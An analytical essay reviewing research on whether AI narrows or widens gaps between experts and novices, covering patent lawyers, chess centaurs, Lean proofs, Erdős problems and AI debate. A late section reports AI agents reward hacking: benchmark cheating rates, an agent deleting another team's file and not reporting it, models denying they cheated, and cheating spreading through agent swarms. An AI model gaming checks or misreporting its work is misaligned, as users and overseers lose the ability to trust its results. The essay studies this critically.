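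The average of zero therefore combines two opposite effects. A consultant can hand in the AI's press release unedited, but a shopkeeper has to describe the business, choose suitable suggestions, and carry them out with the money and time available. Weaker entrepreneurs may have got worse advice because they described their problems less clearly, or may have followed bad advice that a stronger entrepreneur would have ignored. They may also have asked about harder problems or had too little money to carry out good advice. Past profits reflect all of these factors, so the result can't be attributed to business knowledge alone.

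*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) measured knowledge more directly. At Texas A&M University, 179 students, mostly undergraduate engineers, spent at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the others could use textbooks, videos, other people and anything else except language models. All the students took a 15-question test beforehand and another exam afterwards.

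ChatGPT raised the average score, but the gains were very uneven. Students' "AI Interaction Competence" predicted who would gain, while their university grades and prior knowledge of the subject did not. This competence is skill at prompting a model, filtering and checking its answers, and refining the request. Students with a lot of it gained far more than average, while those with little gained hardly anything or did worse.

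The divide Anand and Idan found is therefore between people who are good and bad at using AI, not between experts and novices in a subject. Skill with AI and knowledge of the subject are unusually hard to separate in their experiment because the subject was language models, and someone who has used ChatGPT a lot has probably picked up some facts about how it works. The students also rated their own skill with AI in the survey before the experiment, and people who feel at ease with a tool may study harder with it.

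Giving novices a conceptual map, with the essential topics in a sensible order, made their results less uneven. The map showed them what to ask about and when, which is a small part of what an expert knows. This suggests that subject knowledge may help people decide what to ask, even though it didn't predict how much they gained.

Studies of software developers disagree about who gains more from AI. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, Cui and colleagues found that a coding assistant increased the number of completed tasks by 26% on average, with larger effects among less experienced developers. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) used data from more than 160,000 developers and found that the gains went mainly to experienced developers, with little sign of a benefit for those early in their careers. Cruces and colleagues, who summarise both studies, also mention a university debating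 competition in which the more able debaters gained more from AI. Debaters have to use the AI's material against a live opponent, so copying it isn't enough.

### Patent lawyers with and without AI

Almost all of these studies measured what people produced while they had access to AI. In a randomised trial with 133 patent lawyers, the economist David Autor and six researchers at Google also tested whether using AI for three months changed what the lawyers could do alone (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*).

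Patent drafting is a demanding test because small wording choices matter. A patent's claims define what it protects, and calling a part of the invention "essential" can let a competitor leave that part out without infringing. Lawyers learn to avoid such mistakes over years of supervised practice.

Junghwan Park (2026) gives the fullest description of the trial outside the paper, in the Korean-language *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*. Google invited 24 law firms that regularly handle its patents, and 11 took part. Within each firm, the researchers randomly assigned about two-thirds of the lawyers to use AI, for a total of 90 with AI and 43 without. Lawyers with seven or more years of experience counted as senior and the rest as junior.

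The AI group used InFlow, an unreleased writing tool from Google. It could rewrite a selected sentence, insert new text that fit the surrounding text, comment on a draft from the point of view of an editor or expert, and look for inconsistencies. Google updated it several times during the trial, including a switch to the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lawyers in the other group kept their usual legal software and got InFlow only after the three months.

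All the lawyers then did the same tasks, based on imaginary inventions. Two attorneys from an outside firm graded each piece of work without knowing whether its author had used AI. They scored whether a court would enforce the patent, whether it was accurate, complete and clear, and whether the claims were as broad as the rules allow.

| Task | Who could use AI | Finished, without and with AI access | Difference for the AI group |
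|---|---|---|---|
| Draft after about 10 days | AI group | 35 and 70 | +0.34 standard deviations |
| Harder draft after about 90 days | AI group | 31 and 67 | +0.38 standard deviations |
| Review of a flawed draft after about 90 days | Nobody | 29 and 62 | Seniors +0.45, juniors no average difference |

AI improved the lawyers' drafts, especially those of junior lawyers. A difference of 0.34 standard deviations would move a lawyer about 10 places in a ranking of 100 lawyers working without AI. Up to that point, the trial was another example of AI narrowing the gap between junior and more experienced lawyers.

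For the last task, everyone worked without AI to correct a patent draft full of errors and list its strengths and weaknesses. Senior lawyers who had spent three months with the tool did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had spent three months with it did no better on average than other juniors, but according to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, their scores included more high ones and more low ones.

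In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Autor's explanation that only lawyers with a foundation of knowledge could use the tool to improve their skills. Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". A senior lawyer who compares each suggestion with their own idea of a good claim practises finding faults for three months, while a junior lawyer who accepts the suggestions gets better drafts but less practice. Junior scores may have spread more widely because some juniors studied the suggestions and others only used them.

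The evidence for this difference between juniors and seniors is thin. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the review. About a third of each group dropped out, so access to AI doesn't seem to have affected how many stayed. But the lawyers who stayed in the AI group for three months may have been those who found the tool useful, which would make that group's results look better.

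Only 24 of the 91 participants were junior, and seven of those had worked without AI. With groups of 17 and seven, a simple calculation gives the difference between their averages a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the juniors could easily have gained as much as the seniors without the trial detecting it. The same calculation gives a margin of about 0.5 for the seniors, slightly more than their measured gain of 0.45. Adjusting for differences between firms may make both estimates more precise, but seven people would still be too small a sample. When registering the trial, Autor (2025) had planned for up to 350 participants (*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*).

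The seniors' gain, if real, may not reflect better legal judgement. The researchers had generated the flawed draft with AI, and lawyers who had worked with AI text for three months may have learned where such text goes wrong, which is a useful but narrower skill. The lawyers also had four hours in total for the last draft and the review, so if InFlow saved the seniors time on the draft, they had more left for the review. Having them review a human-written draft on a separate day would have tested both explanations.

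Google paid for the trial, provided the tool and employs everyone on the paper except Autor. The outside graders reduce the risk of bias, although Google's lawyers helped write the scoring rules. A firm that worries about training its juniors could also take the results as a reason for caution, so they are not an advertisement.

Shorter experiments give conflicting results on how well people perform after losing the AI. Cruces and colleagues asked their participants about the same business problem immediately afterwards, without the assistant. Less educated people who had used AI did slightly better (0.17 standard deviations) than those who had not, while more educated people did about the same whether or not they had used it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people in which those who lost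 the AI after about ten minutes of help with tasks such as arithmetic or reading comprehension did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it.

The tests differed. In the Argentine experiment, people who had used AI had just read a good analysis of the problem before answering questions about it. Liu and colleagues gave people further problems to solve, where an earlier answer is little help. Losing a tool partway through may also be more discouraging than never having it. The patent lawyers also faced a new problem, but after three months instead of ten minutes, and most of them were experienced professionals. None of these tests can settle whether years of working with AI will make experts better or stop novices from becoming experts.

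### Why the studies disagree

Who gains more depends a good deal on how hard the task is for the AI. AI narrowed the gap in customer support and in the Argentine business problem, where it could do most of the task. The articles at the trading company IG give better evidence, because the people and the AI stayed the same and only the task changed. With AI, programmers and data scientists nearly matched the company's regular writers at planning an article, but not at writing one. In the model, going from planning to writing lowers *a* from a high value, which leaves more for the person to repair.

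Experts reached verified success about twice as often as novices in the Claude Code data, but the data can't be used to test this explanation because everyone used the agent.

If difficulty is the main explanation, the current evidence will go out of date as models improve. AI should start to narrow the gap on tasks where it now widens it, and may then widen the gap on tasks that nobody had attempted with AI before. According to Cruces and colleagues, Benzell and Myers (2026) have a more formal model in which inequality can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, as AI improves. The order depends on whether the people who are good at the parts AI can do are also good at the parts it can't.

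The type of tool may also matter, because a novice who receives a ready-made suggestion doesn't need to know what to ask. The support agents' assistant offered such suggestions, while the Kenyan entrepreneurs had to ask for advice. The developers who used Cursor also fit this explanation, since the less experienced accepted more autocomplete suggestions and the more experienced accepted more of the agent's code. But the bottom half of the consultants seem to have gained most with an ordinary chat window, so open-ended tools don't always favour stronger performers. No experiment here gave experts and novices two kinds of tool for the same task, so it is hard to separate this explanation from the others.

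Ceiling effects can make AI look more equalising than it is. Someone who already scores 9 out of 10 can gain only one point, however much the AI helps. In the model's routine task, the expert can gain at most 25 points and the novice 80. AI removes 49% of the expert's failures on that task and 60% of the novice's, a more even result than the gains in points. On the hard task, AI removes 51% of the expert's failures but only 20% of the novice's.

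Cruces and colleagues checked their data for a ceiling. Among people with AI, 21% of the more educated and 13% of the less educated scored between 9.75 and 10. The limit may have held down some scores in the more educated group, but most people were below it, so it probably accounts for only part of the narrowing. A ceiling can't explain the consultants' results on the shoe tasks, where the average with AI was below 6 out of 10. Profit has no upper limit, which may be one reason the Kenyan experiment could show strong performers pulling further ahead.

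The most neglected explanation is that these studies define "expert" and "novice" differently. Several compare stronger and weaker members of one occupation. Even a weak consultant at Boston Consulting Group has passed a selection process that admits about 1% of applicants, and a new support agent usually answers questions about one company's products. Such people may need little help to recognise a good answer, so their *h* and *r* in the model may already be fairly high. Cruces and colleagues point out that hiring filters out much of the variation in education, and it must do the same for subject knowledge.

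Their own study covers a wider range of people, but its task didn't involve a specialist subject. Anand and Idan tested subject knowledge, but all their participants were students. The patent trial compared lawyers with less than seven years of experience to those with more, and even the juniors knew far more about patents than an inventor writing their own application. The evidence that AI narrows the gap is therefore strongest for people who already know the basics of the job, and much weaker for people who know nothing about the subject and have to judge the answer alone.

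## Whether AI can make the user's understanding unnecessary

People who know nothing about a subject would be at no disadvantage if they never had to judge the AI's answers. The case for thinking this possible rests on three claims, and experiments can test each of them:

1. The AI can find out what the user wants, even if the user can't put it into a prompt.
2. The AI is right so often that a person who checks its work adds little or nothing.
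3. Machines can do whatever checking is still worth doing.

If all three hold for bank reconciliation, someone who has never closed a month's books could ask for a script, answer a few questions and rely on the result. The AI could still make mistakes, as long as a user who knew bookkeeping would not have gotten a better result.

Shumer and Miessler, who expect AI to replace much of knowledge work, come close to holding all three. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a narrower case in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully understood, so Nguyen thinks they gain new tools by building on proofs that machines have written and verified. Goedecke rejects the argument as applied to programming. Collas (2026) resists it in mathematics, following the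 mathematician William Thurston, who held that what mathematicians produce is human understanding.

### Finding out what the user wants

Besides asking the user questions, an agent can look for facts that the user doesn't know. With access to the firm's files, it could read the last twelve reconciliations and work out that the accountant allowed five working days for payments to clear. It could find much of the information in the accountant's long prompt in such files.

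Neither method settles a question the user hasn't decided, such as whether a £40 difference is worth investigating. The AI could explain the options first, and better models should explain them more clearly. But a novice who follows the explanations and makes a sensible choice has learned some bookkeeping from the AI, so understanding was still necessary.

A direct test would compare the results novices get by answering an AI's questions with those experts get by writing their own prompts for the same task, before anyone checks them.

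### Whether people improve on the AI

The model of asking, checking and repairing gives a limit beyond which a person should stop checking. A checker helps only if they rescue more wrong drafts than they spoil right ones:

(1 − a)hr > af, or equivalently a < hr / (hr + f)

With the invented rates used earlier, the expert repairs 56% of wrong drafts and rejects 5% of right ones, so checking improves the results when fewer than about 92% of the drafts are right. The novice repairs 6% of wrong drafts, so checking helps only when fewer than about 55% are right. Both limits would be higher if accepting a wrong draft did more harm than losing a right one.

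Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Their October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, uses AI agents to search for new studies and extract the results. It covers only generative AI, and almost none of its studies were in the earlier analysis, which dealt mostly with older kinds of AI.

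Both analyses use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples.

| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helps people, but a person using AI usually does worse than the better of the two alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives figures for two opposite results within the 2024 average. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = +0.46), but when the AI alone did better, the combination fell short of it (g = −0.54). The physicians who scored far below GPT-4 while using it fit the second result.

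This is good evidence that checking adds little once the AI is the stronger of the two, though it has several weaknesses. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022–23, and that the losses came from tasks where people made decisions. The combination gained on tasks where people created something. Chance also slightly inflates the score of "the better of the two", because when two averages are close, the higher one is often higher by luck.

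The update's figure of −0.35 comes from 171 of its 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't measure how the AI performed alone. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and they included only peer-reviewed studies, which tend to lag behind the latest models. Stronger models should make it harder for a person to add anything, so this lag probably makes the case for using the AI alone look weaker than it is.

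In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the studies that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

Combining separate answers may also work better than letting a person overrule the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed medical professionals and AI models were more accurate than either professionals or models alone, because the two made different errors that cancelled out.

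If three diagnosticians are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Three copies of an equally accurate model that all make the same mistakes are still right only 80% of the time. A doctor who makes different mistakes from the AI can therefore improve the group even if the doctor is less accurate. The people in this study had medical knowledge, so it supports keeping experts involved but provides little evidence on whether a patient's own opinion would help.

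### The chess precedent

People who expect humans to keep contributing often point to chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov then promoted a form of chess in which people play with a computer's help, and these human-computer teams became known as centaurs.

The most famous result comes from a 2005 online chess tournament that allowed any kind of help. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton (rated 1685) and Zackary Stephen (rated 1398), won using three ordinary computers and four chess programs. They beat a team led by the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2.5 to 1.5 in the final, and finished ahead of the Hydra machines, which were far more powerful than their computers.

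HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* quotes Kasparov's summary that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". That combination was also superior to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

Contemporary reports document the win well, but one tournament with a four-game final can't establish a general rule. It is also an odd precedent for the value of subject expertise, because some of the grandmasters had ratings about 1,000 points higher than the winners'. Without computers, a player 1,000 points weaker would expect to score about 0.3% of the available points. Cramton and Stephen were better at running several programs and deciding which to follow, which is closer to skill with AI tools than to knowledge of chess. They were still regular players, so the result doesn't show what a complete beginner could have done.

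The broader evidence that centaurs once matched or beat computers is mixed. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, writes that they outperformed the best humans and the best machines in the freestyle tournaments of 2005–2008. University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from those tournaments with about the same number by computers alone, using a later and stronger program, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves. Centaurs took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice, but slightly less than their share when ranked by the average size of their errors.

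Any advantage that centaurs (humans playing with computer help) had over computers playing alone seems to have shrunk. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, a computer playing alone came first and the best centaur came third. In correspondence chess, players have days to think and may use any program. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, reports winning the world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Strong correspondence events now regularly end without a win.

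A run of draws doesn't prove that the players contribute nothing, since two equally good teams would also draw. Edwards found winning moves in earlier games that the programs of the time had missed, and thinks people may still be able to exploit small advantages through long manoeuvres. A long match between Edwards and a novice who had the same computers and only copied their moves could settle the question.

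*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concludes from this history that human input that was once valuable can stop helping or even do harm as the machine gets stronger. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) adds that people may still contribute, but to a different part of the work.

In simulations, Shoresh paired Maia, a chess program that imitates human players, with Leela, a much stronger one. The pair could in principle play better than either program alone if something chose the right one for each position. A network trained without any chess expertise made this choice better than an expert did. A human style of play might therefore still be useful in a team where no human makes the choices.

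### Accepting a proof without following it

In mathematics, a machine can do much of the checking. A proof checker such as Lean reads a proof written in a formal language. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, accepted axioms or results already proved, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check is the same whether an expert, a novice or an AI wrote the proof. To accept the result, a person has to trust the kernel but doesn't have to trust the author or understand the argument.

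Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches what people meant. One of Erdős's conjectures, which Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) uses as an example, is that for every whole number *n* from 2 upwards, 4/*n* is the sum of three fractions with 1 on top. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20.

Suppose someone writes Erdős's conjecture in Lean using its division for natural numbers, which rounds down to a whole number. Then 4/5 and 1/2 are both 0. For any *n* above 4, the equation becomes 0 = 0 + 0 + 0, and the remaining cases are just as easy. Lean would accept a one-minute proof of a statement that looks like the conjecture but is almost unrelated to it.

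Someone therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, and check that the proof doesn't use an extra axiom. This takes some knowledge, though much less than following the proof, which might run to thousands of lines. A second AI could do this too, and better models should do it more reliably. But Lean's guarantee wouldn't cover the AI's judgment about whether the formal statement matches what someone meant.

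### Amateurs and Erdős problems

The best-documented case of an amateur getting an important proof from AI is that of Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics. In April 2026, he gave GPT-5.4 Pro an Erdős problem in a single prompt. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that the prompt contained only the problem statement.

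The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers greater than 1 in which no number divides another, such as {6, 10, 15}. Erdős gave each set a score by adding up 1/(*n* log *n*) for every number *n* in it. He conjectured that the highest possible score approaches 1 as the smallest number allowed in the set increases. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, had proved a related Erdős conjecture but got stuck on this one.

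"I didn't know what the problem was," Price told Scientific American (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*). Price could see that the output looked like a solution and sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge, who recognised that it was special and notified experts. Lichtman called the raw proof "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Tao then shortened it and found that its method gave them a new way to think about large numbers.

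Price's knowledge of the subject contributed almost nothing to the proof, as the substitution argument predicts. But other people's knowledge was needed before and after the proof. Erdős had chosen the problem and stated it exactly, so the AI didn't have to work out what was being asked. Barreto, Lichtman and Tao judged the answer. Lean could have done part of that work by confirming that the proof was correct, but it couldn't have identified that the method might be useful elsewhere.

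We don't know how many of Price's earlier attempts failed. Price and Barreto had been giving ChatGPT Erdős problems since late 2025, at first picking them at random. By February 2026, according to Semafor, AI tools had helped solve around 100 of the 1,179 problems, initially by finding existing solutions to similar problems in the literature. An amateur who couldn't recognise a bad proof could waste a lot of experts' time by sending them the failed attempts too.

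Experts played a similar role when an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in May. The Mathematical Association of America reports that several leading mathematicians, including Tim Gowers of Cambridge, confirmed the result. People cleaned up the model's output so other mathematicians could read it, and Will Sawin of Princeton improved one of its numerical bounds.

Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of video games have another unusually good check. They write code that might have produced the finished game, compile it, and compare the result with the original byte by byte. An AI agent can keep revising its code until the two match, and somebody who has never programmed can see whether they do. As with the Erdős problems, the goal is exact because another person has already supplied it. But a match doesn't show that the code is readable, which matters to someone who wants to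 change the game.

### AI critics and debates

Most work has no finished original to compare an answer with and no formal statement to prove, so some researchers have tried to help non-experts judge answers by giving them arguments from AI.

In a debate, two models defend different answers and a person who knows less than they do picks a winner. The hope is that each model will expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to follow the dispute. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. The debaters could read and quote the stories. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

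This is a large improvement, but the conditions were favourable. One of two answers was always right, and the software confirmed that quotations were genuine. The judges also had the background to understand the text, even though they didn't have the text itself. A quotation from a story can settle a question for any reader, but a quotation from a tax code may mean little to someone who doesn't know how courts interpret it.

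*Confirmation bias* tested simple forms of help on people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right. The help gave no overall advantage, although seeing arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the AI was wrong. Searching the web made people more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. Whether such help can replace the user's understanding depends on whether it makes people more accurate than they would be if they accepted every answer. Arguments for both answers may help people catch errors but still leave them less accurate overall if the arguments also persuade them to reject correct answers.

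AI critics should get better as models do. But if the same model writes the answer and critiques it, it may miss its own mistakes, just as the three copies that vote together may all make the same mistake. A novice can reduce this risk without knowing the subject by using a critic from another company.

### Agents that cheat on the checks

An automatic check is only useful if the agent has to do the work to pass it. An agent that satisfies a check while defeating its purpose is reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. Its score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

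| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The last figure comes from Faisal (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* also describes one of the scenarios, in which someone asked an agent to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A user who checked only the free space would have thought the job was done.

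Cheating rates vary so widely between models that a novice can avoid much of the cheating just by choosing a different model. But even with a 0.8% chance of cheating on each task, an agent would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. Everyday work may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios do, which would lower that chance.

Asking an AI agent whether it cheated is an unreliable way to find out. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

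Adding an AI reviewer may not solve the problem either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejection by an AI reviewer reduced the spread but did not stop it, since 34% still cheated. A user relying on the reviewer would see that it had caught one cheat and might not suspect that other agents had copied it.

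Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting cheating. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This measures how much a model tends to cheat. A novice could use the results to choose a model, but this doesn't protect them from an unplanned shortcut in their own work.

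Cheating could therefore become a much weaker objection as models improve. The two most recent OpenAI models on Gray Swan's tracker cheat in about 1% of runs. But capability alone may not bring the rate down, because a more capable agent can find shortcuts that a weaker one would miss. Developers have to train models not to take these shortcuts.

The objection that automatic checks are lacking should weaken more unevenly across tasks. AI can extend these checks by translating more mathematics into Lean and writing more software tests, but it can't create them for tasks where the standard is a person's own judgement, such as whether an explanation is simple enough for Tao.

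### Choosing the goal and answering for the result

Even a perfectly reliable AI would need someone to tell it what to do. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* expects that people will still select objectives, weigh social consequences and resolve conflicts between goals. It also warns that requiring people to approve every action could slow science without making it more reliable.

Better models won't remove the need to choose, because a choice between cheaper medicine and faster medicine depends on what people want. But better models may well reduce how much a person has to know to choose sensibly. A patient deciding between two treatments needs to know how each would affect their life, and an AI could explain that without teaching them how the drugs work.

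Someone also has to take responsibility for the result. The Leiden Declaration, which more than 3,000 mathematicians have signed, urges researchers who distribute AI-assisted work to make sure it is verified and properly cited, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Similarly, an accountant who signs a firm's accounts remains responsible for them, whether a person or an AI wrote the reconciliation script.

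This objection doesn't depend on how good the models are, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it first seems to. Company directors are already responsible for engineering and legal work they don't understand, and they rely on specialists and auditors. Responsibility gives people a reason to arrange good checks, but they need to understand the work themselves only if nobody else can check it or if a law or professional rule requires them to.

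The strongest objection is that some people want the understanding itself. In September 2026, Tao published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and warn that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could damage mathematics. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required finding new ideas that others could then learn. AI can now produce the solution before any person has learned those ideas.

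Nguyen, replying to the declaration, agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". People once put enormous effort into determining longitude, and hardly anyone regrets that satellite navigation now does it for them. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich who also replied, agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. Doğan thinks the medallists missed a chance to change that.

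The comparison with longitude works for a sailor, who wants to reach port, but not for someone who wants to understand how a ship's position can be worked out from the stars. An AI can explain the method, and a better AI may explain it better, but the person still has to learn it. Similarly, some mathematicians in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* thought AI might eventually surpass people at every mathematical task, but denied that this would mean mathematics had been "solved".

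This objection holds however much AI improves, but it applies only where understanding is part of the goal, as it is for mathematicians and students. A firm that needs its accounts reconciled, by contrast, mostly wants them to be right.
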